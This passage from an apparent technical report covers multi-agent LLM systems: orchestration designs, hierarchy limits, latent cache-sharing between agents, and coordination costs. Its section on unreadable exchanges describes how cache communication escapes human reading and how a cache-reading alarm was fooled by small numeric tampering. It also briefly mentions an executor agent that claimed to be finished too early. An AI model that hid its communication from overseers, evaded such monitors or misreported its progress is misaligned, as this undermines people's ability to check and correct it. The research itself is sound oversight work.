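Agents could also drift within their own areas. In the earlier account of the browser project, Lin writes that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. Cursor also changed its models and prompts as it moved from one design to the next, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

### Five ways to organize a group

Kim and colleagues compared orchestrators with other arrangements while holding the tools, prompts and budget constant. They tested five architectures:

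- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent workers never communicate, and the system simply joins their answers together.
- In a centralized group, an orchestrator assigns work to the workers and checks what they return.
- In a decentralized group, all agents debate with each other until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

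Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran in each architecture on four benchmarks. Only eight ran on the other two benchmarks, because Anthropic had retired the ninth by then. This makes 260 configurations. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change with independent workers or an orchestrator. On the financial tasks, for example, an increase of 80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

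| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

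Debating agents outperformed an orchestrated group on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and all four kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%, so using several agents was about as likely to reduce performance as to improve it.

The records of individual runs suggest why the results differed so much. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined three useful reports. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. The orchestrator split the same task among three workers, assigning one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could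 already see the inventory.

Orchestrated groups also needed more turns, averaging 27.7 per trial compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an increase of 285%. The increase was 58% for independent workers, 263% for debate and 515% for hybrid groups. Every architecture had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens, so a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and an orchestrated group about 170.

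The study's most dramatic figures concern errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for a group with an orchestrator. These factors measure traces, the records of what agents did during a run. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, so a factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that a group gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The task-level factor is much smaller:

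error factor = share of tasks the group fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Across their whole study, independent workers failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, which gives a factor of 1.18. Orchestrated groups failed 53.7%, a factor of only 1.01. An orchestrator therefore seems to remove most of the harm done by splitting up the work, but on average it doesn't make the group more reliable than one agent.

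Orchestrators did reduce some kinds of mistakes. Agents failed to use an already established fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in hybrid groups, where workers could receive information from two directions.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the programming and command-line tests. But debate helped on office tasks, where a single agent already completed 62.9%, and an orchestrator made results considerably worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent completed 34.4%. The effect in their statistical model is also no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the similarity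 of results within each benchmark. The full model was more useful for choosing an architecture. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% by chance.

The results are weak evidence about a group like Cursor's. The models date from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most groups had at most four agents, and a separate test of larger groups stopped at nine. In that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while orchestrated groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five. Kim and colleagues conclude that when a group with a fixed budget grows beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning. This limit depends heavily on the budget. Four agents that share 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each, whereas Martin's team of 1,000 wrote an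 average of about 2 million per agent.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on web research. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Cursor does the opposite, using its strongest models as planners and generally cheaper ones as workers, and two such combinations eventually passed every SQLite test. The kind of work may explain the difference. In web research, much of the difficulty is in finding and interpreting evidence, which the workers do. In building a database, the planners make a few early design decisions that affect everything that follows.

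### How many workers one orchestrator can manage

An orchestrator can't read more reports than fit in its context. Anthropic's latest models have a window of a million tokens, and so does Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Suppose that half the window is usable for reports, with the rest reserved for instructions and the orchestrator's own reasoning. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, the number an orchestrator can read is

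F = 500,000 / 2,000 = 250

A group that needs more than 250 workers needs orchestrators that report to other orchestrators. With L levels of reporting, the most workers it can have is

N = F^L

Two levels of orchestrators allow 62,500 workers, and three allow about 15.6 million. Three levels are therefore more than enough for a million workers, and each orchestrator would have to read only 100 reports. The organization would need 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 orchestrators, or about one for every 99 workers.

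Every level also loses information when it summarizes. If each level preserves a share p of what matters, the share that reaches the top after L levels is p^L. With three levels, that is about 86% if each preserves 95%, 73% if each preserves 90%, and only 51% if each preserves 80%. Instructions pass down through the same levels, and if they also keep 95% at each one, a fact that goes from a worker to the top and back down to another worker has a 74% chance of arriving.

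The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each orchestrator reads one report from each subordinate, and has to fit only one round of reports in its context.
- The model can use 500,000 tokens of reports as reliably as it uses a few thousand.
- Each level loses the same share of what matters, whatever the level below has already lost.
- Information travels only through reports, without a shared memory store or repository that lets an orchestrator look things up.

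Shared records make the calculation too pessimistic, but the figure of 95% may be very optimistic. An orchestrator with 100 subordinates has to condense 200,000 tokens into a 2,000-token report, which leaves 20 tokens, or about 15 words, for each subordinate. One level higher, a report of the same length covers 10,000 workers, with a fifth of a token for each. Orchestrators can preserve 95% of what matters only if most workers have nothing to report that anyone higher up needs to know.

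Some information is also much easier to lose than the average fact. In the legal review tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, when the workers had read two contradictory figures, they reported both only 35.2% of the time. If each of three levels passed on contradictions at that rate, about 4% would reach the top. Having two workers report the same fact would help if their superiors' omissions were independent, but copies of one model are likely to omit the same facts as unimportant.

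An orchestrator may run out of time before it runs out of context. If a worker needs time T to finish a task, and the orchestrator needs time h to read the report and write the next brief, the orchestrator can keep at most T/h workers busy. If T is an hour and h is a minute, the limit is 60 workers rather than 250. Three levels would then cover only 216,000 workers, so a million would require a fourth level, and the share of information reaching the top would fall to 81%. Cursor's integrator hit a similar limit. Longer tasks raise the limit, but a worker that has misunderstood its brief can waste more time before anybody notices.

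### Orchestrators trained for the job

Most orchestrators are ordinary models prompted to manage others. Developers can also train a model for the role through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to high scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the role into five decisions: when to start a worker, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop.

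A single score for the group's result is a poor guide to an orchestrator's decisions. If all the agents share the score, a useful brief and a useless one get the same credit. The score also doesn't show whether the fiftieth worker was needed, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Some developers therefore add rewards for orchestration itself, such as for saving time through parallel work, dividing the task correctly or combining the results well. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 give their training signal to individual agents and only 8 to the orchestrator.

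Zhang found no method in the collection that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Developers have handled this with prompts and harnesses instead. After Cursor stopped using a judge, its executor claimed to be finished too early. In the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes, the lead received 19 reminders from the harness about the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

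The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Moonshot's Agent Swarm. Moonshot trained it with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and released it in January 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5. According to Kimi, the company's product site, it could run up to 100 subagents in parallel, make more than 1,500 tool calls and work 4.5 times as fast as sequential execution. For K2.6, released in April, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* gives limits of 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls, with the same speed-up. The system now runs on K3.

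Tripling the maximum number of subagents would make little difference if part of each job can't be divided. Suppose that a share f of the work has to happen in sequence, including the orchestrator's planning and its final summary. With n workers, the speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

If f is 21.4%, a hundred workers give a speed-up of 4.5 and three hundred give 4.6. This calculation only illustrates how the figures could fit together. Most jobs may also use far fewer subagents than the maximum.

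*SwarmBench* (2026) measured separately how many agents work at once and how much time this saves. Its parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once. Its parallelism gain is the time the subtasks would have taken one after another, divided by the time the group took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the models tested, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. *SwarmBench* attributes gains to avoiding unnecessary waiting and repeated work, so training an orchestrator to start more workers helps only if it also learns to divide the job well.

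Agent Swarm also seems to improve results. Doubleword's *agent swarm* cites Moonshot's technical report for a gain of 17.8 percentage points over a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Doubleword, which sells access to models, argues that training helps but that other models can use the same pattern. In its own example, an orchestrator gave each file to exactly one worker, and the group finished using 5.6 million tokens. A single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7% of the files, mostly because it re-sent its growing transcript to the model at every step. This supports Lin's view that much of the benefit of dividing work comes from shorter contexts, which an orchestrator can provide without special training.

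Academic experiments are much smaller. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a model called ParaManager to send subtasks to a pool of three other models. ParaManager first learned from 4,470 successful attempts at mathematics problems, with preference given to attempts that recovered from a tool failure. It then practised on 3,742 problems that a model from the pool had solved in some but not all of eight attempts, because problems that are always or never solved reveal little about which decisions were good. ParaManager could make up to four calls at once over at most 12 rounds, so the experiment doesn't test the skills needed to manage hundreds of workers.

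### One lead and 999 helpers

In Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in November 2026, Martin and his colleagues tested how far a single orchestrator could go with general-purpose tools. Their first proof had relied on Prove2Me's graph of statements and occasional direction from a researcher, and they removed both for this second one. They told one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them to 999 helpers. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. They gave no other guidance on how to organize.

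The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), each with a one-line description. They also had the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. The hardest part of dividing the goal was therefore partly done, but with 999 helpers, each statement still had to be divided among almost 17 agents on average.

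The team finished in 28.7 hours, about one-ninth of the 11 days the first project took. Its proof was nearly 2 million lines long, one-seventh the length of the first project's 13 million. The team used roughly 2 billion output tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), plus the cost of input tokens.

The result shows that a strong model can organize a project of this size without a purpose-built platform, at least when it receives a good list of milestones. It can't show how much the lead contributed, because the new run used a newer model, many more agents and different tools, and it started with material from the old one.

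The lead could not have managed the team through long reports alone, because one 2,000-token report from each helper would have come to about 2 million tokens, twice the size of the lead's context window. The agents also had a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes, recorded finished work and looked up what they needed, so not all information had to pass through the lead. Martin's team chose a standard SQL database because its transactions could handle 1,000 agents writing at once and the model could already use one.

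Mathematics also allows unusually short reports. Once Lean has checked a proof, the lead only needs to know which statement is finished. Reports from all 999 helpers, at 20 tokens each, would total about 20,000 tokens. In the shop, a helper writing an equally short report would mention that the customer query was faster but leave out the finance department's spreadsheet.

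## Sharing internal state and learned weights instead of text

Martin's lead agent and its 999 helpers exchanged information as text, through instructions, notes and database entries. A model turns text into long lists of numbers as it reads, and every copy with the same weights can use those numbers. In principle, one copy can send them to another instead of writing text for it to read.

A developer can also train the model on its copies' experience, so that what they learn is shared through the weights. This takes far longer, but every new instance then starts with the lessons without using any context for them.

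### The key-value cache

In each of its layers, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To interpret a new token, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again at every step.

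*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. A layer computes several sets of keys and values side by side, called heads, and the head dimension is the length of each list. With 80 layers, 8 heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs about 330 kilobytes. A context of 100,000 tokens then takes up about 33 gigabytes as a cache and about 450 kilobytes as plain text. Over a 300-megabit-per-second connection, the text would arrive almost instantly and the cache in about 15 minutes.

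Newer designs need much less space. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V2 compresses the keys and values it stores. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers keep a full cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) goes further by letting layers share one cache and storing its numbers at lower precision.

| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
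|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 6.9 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 6.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 GB |

The last figure leaves out a small cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the context. Even without it, the cache is about 200 times the size of the text.

### Reusing an identical opening

One kind of cache sharing is already routine. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so instances that start with the same text have the same cache for that part. A server can compute it once for all of them, as *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026) describes. This is why AI companies can offer discounts for cached prompts.

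The openings have to match exactly. A different word near the start changes the cache for everything after it, so a harness should put the common prompt first and each worker's own task last. Sharing the cache saves computation but passes no new information between instances, because they all received the same text.

### Passing one agent's cache to another

Suppose copy B in the shop gave copy A its whole cache. A's context would then include the note about the finance department's spreadsheet, even if B would have left it out of a message. It would also include the old column name, `cust`, which A would have to identify as out of date.

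B could achieve the same by sending its whole context as text, because A, a copy of the same model, could compute the same cache from it. Sending the cache spares A from reading the text and B from writing a summary that might leave something out. The cache can hold information beyond the text only if B has also reasoned without writing its thoughts down.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built LatentMAS, which does both. Normally, a model turns the output of its last layer into a word and then reads that word back in. A LatentMAS agent instead feeds the last layer's output directly back in, for up to 80 steps. The harness then places the agent's entire cache in front of the next agent's, layer by layer. Only the last agent writes an answer. The system requires no extra training.

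The researchers tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, mainly with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with agents that passed text, it scored 2.8% higher on average when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% higher when several specialists reported to a summarizer. It was also about four times as fast.

The gains in accuracy were uneven. On six of the question sets, with the agents working in sequence, LatentMAS scored between 1.6 points lower and 5.4 points higher than the text agents. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more problem solved. Token use on the competition changed much more, falling from 38,596 per problem with the text agents to 8,953 with LatentMAS.

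### Whether the receiver uses the contents

A higher score doesn't prove that the agents communicated, because the extra cache might help the receiver regardless of what it contains. To test this, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) gave receivers the cache from a different question.

On standard tests, using the wrong question's cache made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B got 93.68% of school mathematics problems right with either the correct cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the benefit there came from having some well-formed cache, since the receiver could see the question and work out the answer itself.

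The result was very different when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four made-up pairs of words and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. With the sender's cache of those pairs, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, compared with 23% to 25% with an irrelevant cache. Given the cache from a different set of pairs, it answered from that set about 64% of the time, so a cache can also mislead the receiver.

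This second case is closer to the shop, where each copy has information the other lacks. But the test facts were very simple, and a receiver might miss one note about a spreadsheet among 100,000 tokens of unrelated work.

Another audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), found that passing caches raised Qwen3-4B's score on harder mathematics by 15 points. When the message came from a different problem, 8.33 of those points remained, so the other 6.67 depended on the message's contents.

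### Too many caches for one context

Passing caches doesn't get around the limit on context length, because a received cache takes up as many positions in the receiver's context window as the original text did in the sender's. An orchestrator with room for 250 reports of 2,000 tokens each has room for only five caches of full 100,000-token contexts.

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with just three senders. Each sender read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a receiver had to combine the facts. On every task, the three full caches left Qwen3 8B too little room for an answer.

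In their remedy, CacheBack, the sender adds the receiver's question to the end of its own context, measures which earlier tokens the model attends to when processing the question, and sends only those. With a quarter of the tokens, Qwen3 8B answered 55.3% of 50 questions fully correctly, compared with 40.7% when the senders wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 seconds to 192. With one token in 32, Ministral 3 14B improved from 38.7% to 59.3%.

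These gains are large, but they may come more from quoting the sender's sources than from sharing internal state. Most of what CacheBack selects is text from those sources, which the sender can transmit as ordinary tokens. The written reports were summaries, which lose details. A test in which senders picked out passages and sent them as text would show how much the internal state contributes.

CacheBack also depends on somebody asking the right question. A wouldn't ask about a spreadsheet it had never heard of, so the method could filter out a fact that A would have received from B's full cache.

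### Different models and live sharing

Different models can't use each other's caches without conversion. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache and blend it into another's. In the main tests, the receiver, a very small model called Qwen3-0.6B, scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with text messages, and the method was 2.5 times as fast on average. But both models had to receive the same input. When Cheng and colleagues tested a released version with facts only the sender had, they detected no transfer of those facts.

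*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a translator for cases where the receiver doesn't have the sender's source. This translator beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 models. Identical copies don't need a translator, which is an advantage of building a group from one model.

Researchers have also tried passing activations, the numbers inside a model at one moment, instead of a whole cache. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model pauses partway through its layers, mixes in another model's activations and continues. This improved results by up to 27% compared with communicating in text, and used less than a quarter of the compute.

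Copies can share a cache while they are still writing. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) describes copies of QwQ-32B that could see each other's reasoning as it appeared, and compares this to people editing one document together. Without special training, the copies divided up mathematics problems and checked each other's work. Live sharing could prevent some stale reads, because a copy would see another copy's decision to rename a column as soon as it was written. But all their reasoning has to fit in one context window, so the method suits a handful of copies better than a thousand.

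All of these experiments used models that researchers can run on their own machines, most of them small, and the tasks were mainly questions with short answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether exchanging caches would help strong agents work together better on a long project.

### Training the common weights

A developer can pool experience more permanently by collecting records of what many instances did, selecting the useful ones and training the model on them. Every instance that starts with the new weights then has what the model learned. If most copies of a model run into the same bug, for example, training could remove the need for each project to keep a warning about it.

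*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, then training a single model to imitate them through on-policy distillation. In this method, the single model writes its own answers, and training moves its choice of words closer to what the specialists would have chosen. This shows that one set of weights can absorb skills learned separately. However, the specialists learned those skills in planned training runs, which are much more orderly than the daily work of a thousand agents.

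This route is too slow for coordinating work in progress. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 about three months apart. If lessons reached users only with a new release, a lesson learned just after K2.5 came out would have arrived long after a team like Martin's had finished its proof.

Lessons can also interfere with each other, because the same weights serve every task. Training moves the weights a small step η against the gradient g₁, the direction in which the error on the first lesson grows fastest. The error on a second lesson, with gradient g₂, then changes by about

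−η(g₁ · g₂)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the second error falls too. If they point in opposing directions, the second error rises and the model gets worse at something it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Training specialist models separately avoids this conflict at first, but it can return when the developer merges them.

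Local facts are especially likely to clash. One shop's database has a column called `customer_id` and another's has `cust`, so neither name belongs in weights both shops use. Such facts fit better in a text store, where an agent can also correct them within seconds. New weights also create a problem for groups that pass caches, because a cache computed with the old weights may mislead a copy running on the new ones.

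### Exchanges that people can't read

If the shop's agents coordinate by text, the owner can read their messages to find out why the report's layout changed, and software can scan them for signs of trouble. Neither method works directly on a cache, and Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a readable transcript among the drawbacks of this kind of communication.

One reply is that software can translate an agent's unwritten reasoning into text, as LatentMAS does in its "debug mode". This should help people find mistakes, although a translation could omit something that affected the next agent. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since models sometimes leave out factors that influenced their answers, but people can still learn more from it than from an untranslated cache.

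Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model to answer factual questions from a compressed version of a cache. The sender also makes a public statement, and an alarm goes off if the facts in the cache fit the statement too poorly. In tests with made-up facts and Qwen3-4B, the small model got 99.5% of the facts right. The alarm caught 93.1% of substituted caches that differed in one fact, with false alarms on 5.07% of honest messages. A stricter setting caught 83.9%, with false alarms on 0.93%. If 999 helpers each sent one honest message per round, the first setting would produce about 51 false alarms per round and the second about 9.

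The reader can check only what somebody has thought to ask, and it chooses from a list of possible answers. It also failed against deliberate tampering. In about 70% of tests, changing the size of the cache's numbers by 1% gave the receiver a false answer without setting off the alarm. Some changes disappear when the software compresses the cache, so the reader cannot detect them. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the reader with checks that nobody has altered the cache in transit. Those checks would stop an outsider, but not a sender that produced a misleading cache.

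A group can also choose methods that keep more of the exchange in words. The copies in *Hogwild! Inference* share a cache of written reasoning that people can also read. People can turn CacheBack's excerpts back into text, except for any unwritten reasoning sent with them. New weights are as unreadable as a cache, but a developer can inspect the records before training on them.

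## What keeping in step costs in tokens, time and money

Sharing caches is still experimental, so the instances in most groups coordinate by reading each other's text. Every token an instance reads costs money, and in a large group reading the updates costs far more than writing them.

### When everyone reads everything

If each of N instances writes 500 tokens of updates an hour and every instance reads all of them, each reads about 500N tokens an hour and the group reads about 500N². A group that grows tenfold therefore reads a hundred times as much.

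The table prices this at $8 per million input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that rate for the model, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Instances | Each reads per hour | Group reads per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | $0.40 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5 million | $40 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 million | $4,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 50 billion | $400,000 |
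| 1,000,000 | 500 million | 500 trillion | $4 billion |

The 10,000 instances together write only 5 million tokens an hour, which costs $200 at the output price of $40 per million. Reading those tokens costs 2,000 times as much, or $400,000. The instances also couldn't hold them all, because they would fill a million-token context window every 12 minutes.

Even the $400,000 estimate is too low, because the harness resends an agent's whole context at every step. Recently processed text costs only $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2, but after 40 more steps, rereading it has cost as much as the first reading.

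Reading also takes time. The research group Epoch AI measured how long models took to start answering as their prompts got longer. Each extra page added roughly the same delay for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but the delay per page grew with prompt length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol.

### Filters, topics and summaries

Some of this reading is repetition. Parakhin cites measurements in which 86% of tokens were duplicates in groups without a hierarchy, and 72% in groups that worked in a chain. Resending a document only when it has changed removes most of this duplication, but each agent still reads everything new. To save more, a group has to withhold some updates from some of its members. The table shows how much this could save for 10,000 instances.

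| What each instance reads | Tokens each per hour | Group's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 5 million | $400,000 |
| The 1% that a filter selects | 50,000 | $4,000 |
| One topic, shared by 50 instances | 25,000 | $2,000 |
| One summary of 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | $160 |

A filter reduces the bill, but the bill still grows in the same way as instances are added. In a group of a million, 1% of the updates is again 5 million tokens an hour for each instance. If each of the 10,000 instances ran its own filter on Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens, the filtering would cost $50,000 an hour. A single shared filter would need to read each update only once, but it would need information about what all 10,000 instances were doing. In the shop, it would forward the note about the finance department's spreadsheet only if it had a record that copy A was about to change the report's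 layout.

With subscriptions by topic, the cost grows in proportion to the size of the group if new members get new topics. If they join existing topics instead, the N² growth returns. Subscribers also miss relevant facts posted under other topics. For example, A would miss the spreadsheet warning if copy B posted it under "finance" and A subscribed only to "database".

The summary is cheapest, even after adding about $40 an hour for agents to read all the updates and write the summary, but it keeps only one token in 2,500. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists communicating by summaries among its four design principles. In its tests of systems with one to seven agents, cost rose roughly in proportion to size, while performance was best at an intermediate level of complexity.

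Reading everything costs $40 an hour for each of the 10,000 instances, so it is worthwhile only if missed updates would spoil more than $40 of work per instance per hour. That seems unlikely for most updates, but a few, like the spreadsheet warning, may be worth sending to every instance.

### A common prompt for a million instances

A common prompt is much cheaper per reader than a stream of updates, because nobody has to write a new one every hour and every instance reads the same text. If a million instances each read a 20,000-token prompt once, they read 20 billion tokens. Providers charge less for each reading after the first because they can reuse the key-value cache.

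| Model | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $160,000 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $160,000 | $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Storing a prompt of this length costs well under a dollar either way. The discount applies only once the text is in the cache, so starting all million instances at the same moment could mean paying full price for many of them.

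The table assumes each instance reads the prompt once. If each instance takes 100 steps and rereads the prompt at each one, the prompt costs $400,000 on Fable 5.2 with the discount and $16 million without it.

The discount also makes it expensive to correct a common prompt while instances are running, because everything after the correction must be processed again at full price. If each of the million instances has 100,000 tokens of context by then, reprocessing it all costs $800,000, compared with $20,000 to read it from the cache. Adding a 50-token correction to the end of each context instead would add only $400 to the $20,000. It is therefore cheaper to leave the outdated line in place and contradict it later, but an agent may then follow the outdated line.

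### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

Adding agents may not finish a job any sooner, because part of the work usually has to happen in sequence. This limit, which also appears in the calculation for Moonshot's Agent Swarm, is called Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can make it more than 20 times as fast. The limit on agents that share a lock has the same form.

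Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law with sets of programming tasks in which 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could happen in parallel. Under the law, five agents can speed up this work by at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained the most speed on the most parallel sets. On the least parallel sets, they used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Teams that chose their own tasks had a median speed-up of 0.88, so they were usually slower than a single agent. As these teams grew, they used more tokens without getting faster.

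Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) applies the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors take on larger problems, which are easier to divide. If 100 agents spend 5% of their running time on sequential work and the rest working in parallel, one agent would need about 95 times as long to do the same work. The shop couldn't use 100 agents to speed up one nightly report, but it could if it had a thousand.

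Neither calculation includes the effort of keeping agents consistent with each other. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law adds it. In the form that *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives, N processors do the work of

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α measures contention, the time lost to queues and sequential work, and β measures the delay from keeping separate copies of data consistent. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) points out that Amdahl's law is the special case in which β is zero. When β is greater than zero, output reaches a peak and then falls.

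The reason is easier to see from the time that a fixed job takes:

T(N) = T(1) × [(1 − α)/N + α + β(N − 1)]

The first term is the work the agents divide among themselves, which shrinks as the group grows. The second is the sequential part, which stays the same. The third grows with each new agent, because every other agent has one more to keep up with. This happens, for example, when every agent reads everything the others write and each writes a fixed amount of updates, however small its share of the job. The total time is shortest when N = √((1 − α)/β).

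With illustrative values of α = 0.03 and β = 0.0001, a job that would take one agent 100 hours includes three hours of sequential work, and each additional agent adds 36 seconds of catching up.

| Agents | Hours to finish | Equivalent number of single agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| 49 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| 98 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 103 | 0.97 |

At the peak, 98 agents do the work of about 20. Using 49 agents would take only half an hour longer, so the other 49 are poor value. If subscriptions by topic cut β to a hundredth of its value, the peak would move to about 985 agents, but they would do the work of only 31 because the three sequential hours would remain.

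### Whether agents follow such a curve

Estimating α and β for a real group means measuring its output at several sizes and fitting the curve to the results. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave this to future work. The closest thing to a fit for AI agents may be *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, in which a programmer who runs four coding agents estimates α at 0.12 and β at 0.032. With these values, output peaks near five agents. Four agents produce 2.29 times as much as one, and eight produce 2.20 times as much.

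The programmer based α on records of time spent planning and reviewing, but chose β without fitting it to data. The four agents work on separate projects, so β represents the burden on a person of switching attention between them. The model plausibly describes how many agents a person can supervise closely, but it doesn't measure how well agents keep in step with each other.

Token use gives some indirect evidence of coordination overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight kinds of web application. Total token use rose with every increase in group size, and beyond about eight agents it grew faster than the number of agents, as it would if each agent had to keep up with all the others. Tokens per agent were lowest at around six to eight agents, which they treat as the optimum, but the fall up to that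 point could come from dividing a fixed amount of token use among more agents.

Accuracy can also peak as agents are added. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups running Qwen2.5-72B got 60.78% of abstract algebra questions right with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The decline persisted when the researchers held context length fixed, so they attribute it to coordination overhead. The percentages fit a set of 51 questions, which would make the drop from four agents to eight only four answers. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested AI research agents with up to eight subagents and found no such decline. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of subagents.

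*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) fits a formula to results from groups of up to 30 agents to estimate how many independent answers a group provides. When copies of a small model debated hard multiple-choice questions, the formula reduced to N / (1 + c(N − 1)), which is Amdahl's law with c in place of α. With c at 0.85, 30 agents provided about 1.2 independent answers. This limit applies to agents answering the same question and needn't apply to agents working on different tasks.

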